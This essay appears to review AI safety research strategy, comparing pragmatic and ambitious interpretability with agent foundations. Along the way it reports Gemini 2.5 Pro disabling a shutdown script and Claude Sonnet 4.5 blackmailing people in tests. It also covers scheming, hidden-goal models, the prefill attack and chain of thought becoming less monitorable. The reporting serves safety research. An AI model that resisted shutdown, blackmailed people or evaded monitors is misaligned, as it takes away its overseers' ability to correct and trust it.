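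The tests are good evidence that current autoencoders were a poor tool for these jobs. Smith and colleagues said, however, that they had become unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should have done best in the probing comparison. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, so even a perfect autoencoder might have needed many latents to represent it. For people who still want a full understanding of networks, the tests are therefore weaker evidence about whether anyone can ever split a network into its true concepts, though the team doubted that such concepts exist.

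In July 2025 Nanda went further in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead, because the obstacles were too great to overcome before companies deploy AI at or above human level. Nanda had moved from expecting a low chance of an enormous benefit to a high chance of a medium one.

### The method in the December statement

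In the new approach, a researcher starts with a theory of how some piece of work would help AGI go well. From this, they pick a "North Star", a worthwhile intermediate goal, and then a proxy task for it. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researcher believe the goal was closer.

Suppose the broad aim is to catch an AI system that secretly works against its developers. One intermediate goal is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. As a proxy task, some researchers can train a hidden goal into a current model and see whether others can discover it without being told what it is. This tests understanding, contrary to the common complaint that proxy tasks are narrow benchmarks unrelated to it. A prediction can also be a proxy task. For example, a researcher who thinks they know why a model deceives people should be able to find a small change to the prompt that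 stops it.

The rules are looser for projects that begin from curiosity. Researchers start in a setting, such as the reasoning of current models, that is likely to matter for several reasons, and explore freely for a fixed period. Google DeepMind aims for two weeks and advises researchers to stop every few days to ask what the big idea is. At the end, they look for a proxy task that can confirm what they think they have found. If there isn't one, they can extend the period once, but should then move to another approach or problem.

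In rough outline, two researchers compared a model before and after reasoning training, word by word. The two versions differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. The researchers hypothesised that the original model could already do this but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the original model write the text and used the trained one only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

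The team wants researchers on every project to try changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, steering it or training a probe before they build anything new. Its example is an investigation of why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes avoided being shut down. The model had to solve a series of maths problems and was warned that the machine would shut down before the model finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

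The team read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Gemini appeared to be confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied, even when they told it that they would delete it and replace it with a better model. So they ended the investigation without using any interpretability techniques. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain the resistance in every model.

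These rules may be too strict, and some of the best evidence for that comes from a group that the Google DeepMind team admires. Jack Lindsey's small team at Anthropic finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. On one project, it spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "assistant" character is before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. Lindsey's team thinks the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with proxy tasks. The Google DeepMind team attributes this to the group's unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty to find, and says that most researchers have neither. That may be right, but it makes the two-week limit a rule for people who can't rely on their judgement, and it's not obvious how researchers can tell whether they are among them.

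### Ten years, or twenty

The team gives two separate reasons for wanting fast feedback. The first is that, although the team is uncertain when AGI will come, it thinks two to five years is likely enough that it particularly values work that would be useful in that period. It accepts that people who are confident of much longer timelines won't feel the same urgency.

The team's other reason for wanting tighter feedback would apply even if AGI were 20 years away. The team believes that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that the same research effort produces faster progress with feedback than without it. It considers either reason enough to support its general approach.

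The first reason rests on a forecast. The second is a claim about how science works, and the autoencoder story is the team's main evidence for it. That story shows that capable people can spend months improving a number that turns out to mean little. But they had quick, precise feedback during those months, and it measured the wrong thing. The lesson seems to be more about choosing the right test than about getting results fast, and the team's insistence on tying every proxy task to a goal suggests it recognises this.

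The team's ten-year premise still leaves time for long programmes, and the team accepts that some work, such as designing new kinds of network, takes longer to give results. But it doubts long bets with no milestones. That doubt counts against agent foundations far more than against a careful attempt to reverse-engineer networks piece by piece.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5, and what the 8% means

The team's favourite example of its approach is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8% when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Writing more realistic tests was a poor alternative because models can recognise text that another model wrote, which rules out most cheap ways of producing such tests.

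In 2024 Google DeepMind's team would have predicted that sparse autoencoders would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as the idea of a test, but the autoencoders did not beat a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. The researchers also understood little about how Sonnet represented that idea, so a partial understanding was enough for an important result.

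The team admits in a footnote that the subtracted direction might also contain something related to misalignment. In that case the subtraction could have produced the bad behaviour, and an unaltered Sonnet might never behave that way with real users. The team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers need to check for it.

The project's history makes the problem a little harder. It began when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in real use and found that it blackmailed people more often in their tests. Steering it in several other directions stopped it from mentioning that it was in a test without making it blackmail anyone. So steering does not in itself cause bad behaviour, which is reassuring. But if researchers prefer the direction that reveals the most misbehaviour, the final percentage partly reflects their choice. Lindsey's group knew of this danger and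 thought it would be wrong to optimise for the misalignment rate.

The 8% is therefore more useful as evidence that the 0% could not be trusted, which was worth knowing before a release, than as an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave. It is less clear that the example supports Google DeepMind's full method, because the team says the work began with curiosity and the proxy task came afterwards.

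### Objections and the team's replies

A researcher who optimises hard for a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, may end up fitting its quirks. The team raises this objection itself, giving the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. The team responds that researchers should keep looking for flaws in their own proxies, test them on different data, and replace any that stop tracking the goal.

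Even a good proxy can be easier than the real problem. In the hidden-goal experiment, the investigators' dataset included the suspicious training documents, so some successful solutions amounted to a clever search through the data. The team doubts that this would work on a real case. Its answer to people gaming proxies relies on researchers noticing such gaps, and in 2024 the team took months to notice that its measure of autoencoders was uninformative. Still, researchers have a better chance of noticing when the proxy is a task they can plainly fail than when it is a reconstruction error.

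**The most important discoveries come from undirected curiosity.** On this view, basic science is valuable because of rare, very large successes that nobody could have planned for, and a two-week limit would prevent them. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a strong version of this argument in reply to the statement. The team says it might be true and that its members disagree about how much weight to give it. They agree that some of the field should work this way. But they think researchers are drawn to curiosity-driven work because it's enjoyable, so there is already more of it than its value justifies, and one more person would do more good on a pragmatic project.

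This reply depends on how the field is currently divided, which the team finds hard to judge. It has the impression that most interpretability researchers favour curiosity-driven basic science, but admits it doesn't know whether full reverse-engineering is overcrowded. If full reverse-engineering isn't overcrowded, the argument about the next researcher is weaker. The two-week limit is milder than it sounds, because someone can spend two weeks on one approach to a hard problem, then try another, and continue for as long as they have new ideas.

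The team's answer to the charge that it is giving up begins with "Maybe?". It is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but it feels better than before about its actual aim, which is for AGI to go well. It can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment, and Leo Gao of OpenAI defended that goal within days. One long-standing critic of the field thanked Nanda for changing direction in public, since most people do it quietly, but added that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

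**Transformative AI may not resemble today's models.** The team expects that if transformative AI arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will look fairly similar to current language models. Someone who disagrees would have reason to doubt nearly all experimental safety research. Even if the technology changes, the team thinks trying hard to understand the best current systems is a sensible policy, because researchers can adapt as it does.

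### How long near-term methods last

One of the simple methods that the team recommends is the prefill attack, in which a researcher writes the opening words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. It works surprisingly well. A commenter on the statement worried that it works because current models don't expect it, and that smarter ones will. They suggested training models now to expect the attack, to see which methods still work. Nanda was willing to do this for a specific question, but he thought that exploring such an artificial model freely would mostly turn up things that don't generalise.

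The team solved the shutdown puzzle by reading the model's chain of thought, and recommends this as one of the first things to try. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda called the ability to read a model's reasoning "so convenient, yet it is also very fragile". He knew that the reasoning is not always faithful. In a study he had worked on, models asked which of two elements had the larger atomic number sometimes gave inconsistent answers when the researchers swapped the order, and wrote plausible reasoning for both. He thought it was more useful to ask whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as sabotaging code, without any sign of it in the reasoning.

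In September 2026, about a year after Nanda's warning, OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, so someone reading it is less likely to catch such behaviour. This is one company's report on its own model, and it doesn't show how fast the method will weaken elsewhere. It does suggest that some near-term tools could become much less useful within a few years, perhaps just as models become capable enough for the tools to matter most.

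The team could fairly reply that it never promised a lasting technique. If researchers try quick methods on each new model and compare them with alternatives, they should find out soon when one stops working, and skill with a model's internals becomes more valuable as written reasoning gets less reliable. But the team also says it is usually best to wait when no good proxy task exists yet. It gives the example of models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The team thinks detecting deception in such models would be extremely important, but is too unsure what they will look like to study them productively. Waiting makes sense if there will be enough time between the first such models and the dangerous ones. If there isn't, some of the work has to start before anyone can test it properly, which is the best argument the chain-of-thought finding provides for slow research.

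### What the team has published since

The statement came out with a companion piece on the research areas the team finds promising. One of them, which Nanda described in his talk, is investigating suspicious behaviour after it is caught. If a model puts a security hole in important monitoring code, its developers must establish rigorously whether it was confused or acting deliberately before they can respond properly. The team had already begun searching transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour. It found some awareness of being tested and odd outbursts such as "My trust in reality is fading", and Google's safety report on the model included part of this work.

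Its next large release, however, was Gemma Scope 2, a new set of sparse autoencoders announced on 22 December 2025, three weeks after the statement. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* describes it as an open set of tools for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes transcoders, related tools that imitate what one part of a network computes so that researchers can trace how a model's internal representations lead to its behaviour.

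This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the team had said it would keep autoencoders in its toolkit, and it welcomes infrastructure that helps other people's projects. Outside researchers can rarely afford to train a full set of autoencoders, so a public set lets them test what they are good for.

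## The case for continuing ambitious interpretability

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal that Google DeepMind's team had given up. He argued that fully understanding neural networks would be worth far more than having partial tools, and that the field can already measure its progress towards that understanding. The second claim directly addresses Google DeepMind's main complaint about its own earlier work, that nobody could tell whether it was making progress.

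### Why partial understanding might not be enough

Gao thinks that behaviour alone often can't show what is going on inside a model. A model that passes every safety test might share its developers' aims, or it might be scheming, which means behaving well while watched in order to pursue other aims later. Both explanations predict the same test results, so running more tests barely helps. Gao compares this kind of testing to looking for a bug by having a program print a few values at a time. Each run gives a small clue, and the clues can add up to a wrong picture. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect it, which often shows at once that several assumptions were mistaken.

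Pragmatic researchers also look inside models, so the disagreement is about how much they need to see. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, gives an example in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) of how a partial look can mislead. Image models usually have a part that detects dogs' heads. Parts in the layer before it detect snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very accurately. A linear probe on that earlier layer will therefore find a "dog detector", even though the network hasn't yet built one. Researchers can often find support for a plausible guess, because so much of a network's activity correlates with it.

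Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. A safety method is more likely to keep working on a new kind of system if developers know why it works, and they are also more likely to foresee a failure. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes broken software by changing settings until the error goes away.

How far interpretability findings carry over to other networks depends on whether different networks learn the same internal parts, which Olah calls universality. Many features recur across image models, and he expected universality to hold more widely, at least to some extent. But nobody can yet test whether knowledge of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, would help with a different type of system.

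A third reason, from a commenter on Gao's post, is that if developers find an internal signal of bad behaviour and select models that don't show it, they favour models that misbehave without producing the signal, which limits its usefulness. Developers who understood why a model misbehaved could correct the cause instead. The commenter thought ambitious work might still succeed in time, partly because timelines are plausibly longer than a few years.

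### Two measures of progress

Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of "full understanding". He thinks the field can manage without one, since AI companies have made very rapid progress without agreeing on a definition of AGI. He proposes two kinds of measure.

The measure he calls feature quality tests whether people's descriptions of a network's features are right. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, such as "text inside quotation marks". A person or another AI model then uses only that explanation to guess how active the feature will be at each word of some new text. The researchers put these guesses into the network in place of the real activations and see how much worse it predicts text. One simple way to score this would be:

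score = (*E*ᵣₑₘₒᵥₑ𝒹 − *E*guess) / (*E*ᵣₑₘₒᵥₑ𝒹 − *E*real)

Here *E*real is the untouched network's prediction error, *E*guess is its error with the guesses, and *E*ᵣₑₘₒᵥₑ𝒹 is its error without the feature. A score of 1 means the explanation captures everything the network uses the feature for, and 0 means the explanation is no better than deleting the feature.

A circuit is the set of parts and connections thought to produce a behaviour, and circuit faithfulness tests check whether it does. The strict version is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace everything that their explanation treats as irrelevant. Suppose they claim that a neuron signals only whether a string in some code opened with a single or a double quotation mark. They replace the neuron's activation with one from other code that has the same kind of mark. If they are right, the model's behaviour shouldn't change, however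 much the two pieces of code differ otherwise. For parts outside the circuit, they can insert activations from any code.

Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures Gao can think of. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve. But these measures can't show which technique is better, so researchers have to rely on measures of intermediate strength for useful feedback. They also have little reason to adopt a stricter measure if their results will then look no more impressive than older ones. Gao's solution is for the field to value rigour more, which depends on reviewers and employers changing what they reward.

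These measures are better than the reconstruction error Google DeepMind used to judge its sparse autoencoders, because they test whether an explanation is true. But they don't test whether the explanation would help make a model safer.

### Circuits in 2022 and 2025

Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison between two studies. In one, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, fills in a missing name. For example, if a sentence says that Mary and John went to a shop and ends with "John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

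The researchers worked backwards from the model's output. They replaced each head's activations with those from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the right name. They identified 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

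Wang and colleagues then checked whether the circuit could do the task as well as the whole model, whether it included everything the model used, and whether it contained anything unnecessary. The circuit did much better than a simpler candidate circuit but failed the hardest tests. They also didn't explain the layers of neurons between the attention heads, although the model can't do the task when researchers disable all of those layers after the first.

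In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights (the parameters that connect one part of a network to another) to zero. In the sparsest models only about one in 1,000 weights is nonzero, so each neuron connects to just a few others and the model is less able to spread a concept across many neurons.

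The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, an algorithm removed as many parts of the model as it could while keeping the error at a fixed target, replacing each removed part's activation with its average. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well. When they removed only the circuit, the model did very badly on the task.

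The clearest circuit chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. It has 12 nodes (neurons and channels that carry information) and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string has to end, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the output. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple and analysed them by hand, spending about a day on each.

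They also used a circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. The researchers worked out that the model averages its signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so the signal should weaken as the text gets longer. They predicted that a very long nested list would make the model use one bracket instead of two, and it did. Long nested lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence for Gao's claim that understanding carries over, although the dense models were also transformers.

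The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' 2022 circuit have 64 channels each, over 1,600 in total, while Gao and colleagues' new circuits have about half a dozen channels and neurons. The new test is also slightly stricter. Wang and colleagues froze the parts outside their circuit at their averages over sentences with the same grammar, so those parts could still supply grammatical information. Gao and colleagues averaged over all of their training text, which removes that information.

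But Gao's team trained its models to be easy to read, so the numbers are evidence that people can build much more readable models, and weaker evidence of how well people can read ordinary ones. Gao acknowledges this in a footnote and guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

His team has tried this on a small scale. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The team calls these results preliminary.

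Another weakness is that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than the ones in the selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares single weights in sparse and dense models of code and simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models appeared to be interpretable on their own, which was not true of the dense models. This is encouraging for efforts to understand a whole sparse model, since a circuit for one task covers only a tiny part of it.

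### AlgZoo: tiny models that remain unexplained

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, released *AlgZoo* as a much smaller target for ambitious interpretability. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. GPT-1 had over 100 million parameters. ARC thinks the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones.

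ARC has a demanding definition of an explanation. Its researchers try to estimate how often a model is right by reasoning from its parameters, without running it on examples. They compare the result with an estimate from random examples that uses the same amount of computing. For ARC to count a model as fully understood, all the coincidences that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained should also add up to no more bits than the optimisation that went into selecting the model.

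For example, one network with 10 parameters receives two random numbers and has to point to the second-largest, which is just the smaller one. ARC showed that its choice depends on whether *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁ is positive or negative, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions the network is always right. The other two contain the line where the inputs are equal, and there *a*₀ and *a*₁ differ by about one part in 2¹¹. This leaves a very thin wedge of wrong answers:

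error rate ≈ 1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The explanation uses 14 bits to check the parameters' signs and sizes, 4 bits to compare the coefficients, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that produced the network.

| Parameters | Task | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
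| 10 | Find the second-largest of 2 numbers | Over 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | Find the second-largest of 3 numbers | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | Find the second-largest of 10 numbers | 95.3% | Partly |

The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. These five mostly track the largest number so far, sometimes leaving one number out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that gets 99% of answers right. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of them to its own design. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if anyone could estimate the trained network's accuracy from its parameters as well as by testing it on random examples.

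Readers took up the challenge in the comments under *AlgZoo*. One found a formula that fits the activity of four neurons almost perfectly, using only the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another explained in detail how the network turns its internal state into an answer. In reply, that reader was asked whether the explanation could become an estimate of accuracy, with the patterns deduced from the weights and not just observed. The reader later posted a longer analysis but wasn't sure it did what was asked.

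AlgZoo is the strongest evidence that full understanding is still far away, at least by ARC's definition. Someone could know a great deal about a network and still fail ARC's test, and it isn't obvious that safety requires passing it. Tiny dense networks may also be unusually hard to understand for their size because they have so little room to keep different computations separate. When Gao and colleagues gave their sparse models more total parameters but the same number of nonzero ones, the models became more capable and easier to interpret. But large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so ARC regards understanding the AlgZoo networks as practically a prerequisite for understanding large ones.

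### A partial view of a large model

Research on large models can give a partial understanding of something vastly more complicated. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain has many specialised processes and a small shared workspace, and that people have conscious access only to what enters the workspace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something that plays a similar role in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They took no position on whether models have experiences.

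Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a model's activations would affect the words it produces later. For each layer they calculate a matrix:

*J* = average of ∂(activations at the final layer) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The average covers a thousand texts and, within each text, the current word and all later ones. The method multiplies the model's activations by *J* and then applies the model's own last step, which turns activations into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it ever does.

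In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared near the top of the list just before Sonnet gave that answer. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, Sonnet answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of concepts into a part made up of a few such directions, which they call the J-space, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new answer among the model's top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, even though the J-space part typically made up 6 to 7% of the representation's variance.

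When researchers suppressed the J-space, Sonnet could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and find answers in a passage, but its accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that required several unwritten steps of reasoning. In some safety tests, the J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing them could bring out harmful behaviour that the model otherwise concealed.

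In 2023, Olah hoped that researchers would find large-scale structures in networks, comparable to a heart or a brain region, and the J-space is a good candidate for one. But the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The researchers also don't know how a concept gets into the J-space.

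Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous model. Well-practised computations can bypass it, so harmful behaviour might too if training had reinforced it enough. Supporters of ambitious interpretability can fairly cite this as a reason to want more than a partial view. Opponents can point out that the team learned this about a commercial model without reverse-engineering it first.

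### Can anyone understand a whole network?

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* liked most of the research but thought the goal was unattainable, because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold it all in mind. Looking up the relevant parts for each question doesn't solve this, since being certain of an answer would still require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model made it wrong. Researchers could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods but not certain, though the commenter didn't see why anyone should call that ambitious.

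Olah's essay contains part of an answer. Programmers don't think in machine instructions, but they can check a claim about a program against those instructions if they need to. He also hoped that features would come in families, so that people could understand a huge number of them as they would a large, well-organised database. If so, it matters less that nobody can hold every detail in mind. But a model could still contain hidden structure. Olah eventually wanted to claim that a model would never deliberately lie, and he thought that might require a complete set of its features. He called this idea vague and highly speculative.

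The commenter had once been more optimistic about getting reliable answers without certainty, but had come to think that self-repair and "negative heads" make it hard in practice. Wang and colleagues found both in their 2022 study. When they disabled the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that don't normally do this took over. They also found heads that push against the right answer, possibly to keep the model from becoming too confident.

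Sparse models seem to have less of this problem, because removing a circuit does destroy the behaviour, but they still have some of it. Gao and colleagues had to remove some redundant parts from their bracket circuit by hand and rescale others to compensate, and they warn that this can hide parts that have several functions.

A harder problem is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues accept that nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way or use the method to interpret one fully. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Gao replies that an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2, because they would find recurring patterns they could use to improve the method. His team would like to continue up to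 the level of GPT-3.

This is a sensible way to proceed, but GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the gap in capability between it and the models that most need checking keeps growing. The team also accepts that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If that is true, no amount of extra computing power would make the ambitious programme work.

### Positions between the two camps

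Some proposals make a serious attempt at understanding, but with a limited target. Gao's team suggests connecting a sparse model to a frontier model only for a narrow range of text, such as text involving deception. Anthropic's circuit tracing gives up some rigour to work on frontier models, and Gao counts it as ambitious. ARC wants algorithms that use a network's structure to estimate quantities such as the probability of a rare failure, whether or not a person can follow the reasoning. It calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

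*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Nanda and Gao, proposes training AI assistants to interpret other models. It argues that pragmatic work pays too little attention to how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones, while ambitious work is very indirect and possibly hopeless. Developers would choose a task that an assistant can do well only if it learns something important about another model's internals, such as predicting the effect of disabling certain neurons. They would train the assistant on a large amount of data and design it so that people can extract what it has learned.

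The post's example is the Predictive Concept Decoder. One part compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. A second part receives only this list and uses it to predict the model's behaviour and answer people's questions, so people can check which concepts an answer came from. More computing and data should improve the system, which is an advantage over circuits that take a researcher a day each.

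But then the assistant, not a person, would have the full understanding. Olah saw this problem in 2023. If people rely on one AI system to check another, they need a reason to trust the checker, which may fail in the same situations as their other safety measures. He was more enthusiastic about AI assistance in which people still verify the important parts. The concept list lets people do some of that verification, although it could leave out exactly what they need to know.

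### Did the near-term tools come from basic research?

If useful tools tend to come out of basic research, cutting that research would eventually leave the field with fewer new tools. The Jacobian lens is a good test case because it takes little compute, it works on current models, and Gurnee and colleagues explain where its parts came from. It improves on the logit lens, an older method that applies a model's final word-scoring step directly to its middle layers. Its use of an average came from a study of how models look up facts, such as which instrument a musician plays. Treating parts of a transformer as linear goes back to earlier work on circuits. Researchers did most of this work to find out how models function, without a particular safety problem in mind.

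The case is weaker for probes and steering vectors. Someone can train a linear probe without any theory of the network, and Anthropic didn't need to find a circuit to make the steering vector in its Sonnet 4.5 audit. Both tools rely on networks representing concepts as directions in their activations. Basic research has helped explain why networks might do this, but people could have found by trial and error that the tools worked. Basic research has contributed more clearly to knowing when such tools mislead. Olah's dog example shows that a probe can mislead, and the backup heads show that the same is true of testing a component by switching it off.

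The Jacobian lens supports keeping some basic research, but it doesn't show that full understanding is the right goal. The studies behind it were useful even though nobody had completely understood a network. They gave results of their own, and people could use them in less than ten years. Studies that produced nothing useful are easy to forget, so one good example can't show what basic research is worth on average.

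The example does give a reason not to apply Google DeepMind's rules to every team. If every project had to beat a simple method on a safety task, some of the studies behind the lens would probably have ended early. A single team can drop basic research and use other people's results for years before it notices the loss, but if every team did this, there would be fewer results to use. For this reason, one commenter was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, provided that both kept publishing. Google DeepMind's decision is therefore easier to defend as long as OpenAI continues its ambitious work.

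## The case for continuing agent foundations research

Agent foundations lost its best-known team in 2024, when MIRI's leaders decided the work was too slow, while ambitious interpretability still has a team at a large AI company. Supporters of agent foundations also can't point to smaller circuits or better scores, as interpretability researchers can. Their case rests on a few theorems, a list of well-described problems and the claim that few people have seriously tried. The theorems show what this kind of research can achieve and how far it is from any AI system that people use.

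### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters to explain what the field is trying to understand. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and he is clever enough to hold every possible version of the game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself, perhaps for the worse. Her decisions are themselves facts about the world she is reasoning about.

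"Embedded Agency" contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. Theorists understand agents like Alexei fairly well. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length, so simpler environments count for more. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But no computer can run AIXI, so it could never exist inside one of the environments it considers. Real AI systems, like Emmy, are part of the world they act in.

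Demski and Garrabrant split the subject into four overlapping problems:

- **Decision theory:** how Emmy can compare actions when she will only ever take one of them.
- **Embedded world-models:** how she can reason about a world too large for her to represent.
- **Robust delegation:** how an agent can build a more intelligent successor that keeps serving its goals. This is the closest to alignment as most people use the word.
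- **Subsystem alignment:** how to search for good solutions without producing something that pursues a goal of its own. Such a thing would have a reason to look aligned whether or not it was, much like the scheming models that Gao worries about.

Even the idea of choosing is harder to define than it looks. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program, which tells it to search for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This seems safe, since no such proof should exist. But consider this statement:

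*P*: if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

Suppose the agent could prove *P*. It would then take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of *P* would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, anyone who can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true can also prove *P*. Given enough time, the agent therefore proves *P* and takes the $5.

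Nobody would build this proof-searching agent, and language models don't choose actions that way, but Demski and Garrabrant think the problem is more general. An agent that wrongly rates an action as bad will avoid it, and may never get the feedback that would correct the mistake.

### Logical induction: beliefs as a market

The field's most developed result concerns a different gap in the theory, which is how to be uncertain about facts that follow from what one already knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from ordinary arithmetic. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. Philosophers have known about this problem since at least 1950.

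*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each statement in a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day *n* means that the reasoner gives the statement a 75% probability that day. Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" publishes more and more proven theorems, like a community of mathematicians adding to a database.

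A trader is a program that produces a set of buy and sell orders each day to profit from the reasoner's mistakes. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day *n* is at most polynomial in *n*. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the proof appears on day *t*, the trader has risked at most *t* × 50 cents. After that, it gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited, where the possible outcomes on each day are those that the theorems published so far haven't ruled out.

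A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit. The main theorem is that for any deductive process, an algorithm exists that produces such prices. The proof constructs it in three steps:

1. List every efficiently computable trader, limit each one's losses with a budget, and combine them into a single firm in which traders further down the list have less weight. If any one trader could exploit the market, so could the firm.
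2. On each day *n*, search for prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−*n*) dollars, whatever turns out to be true.
3. Add up the gains. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1, the firm can't make more than a dollar in total, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader in it.

The second step works only because traders have to change their orders smoothly as prices change. If a trader could buy the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would settle. A trader that has to move smoothly from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither, which is how the method avoids the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

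Several kinds of good reasoning follow from this single requirement. Prices settle down over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. Logical inductors also learn patterns faster than anyone can prove them. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then

ℙₙ(φₙ) → 1 as *n* → ∞

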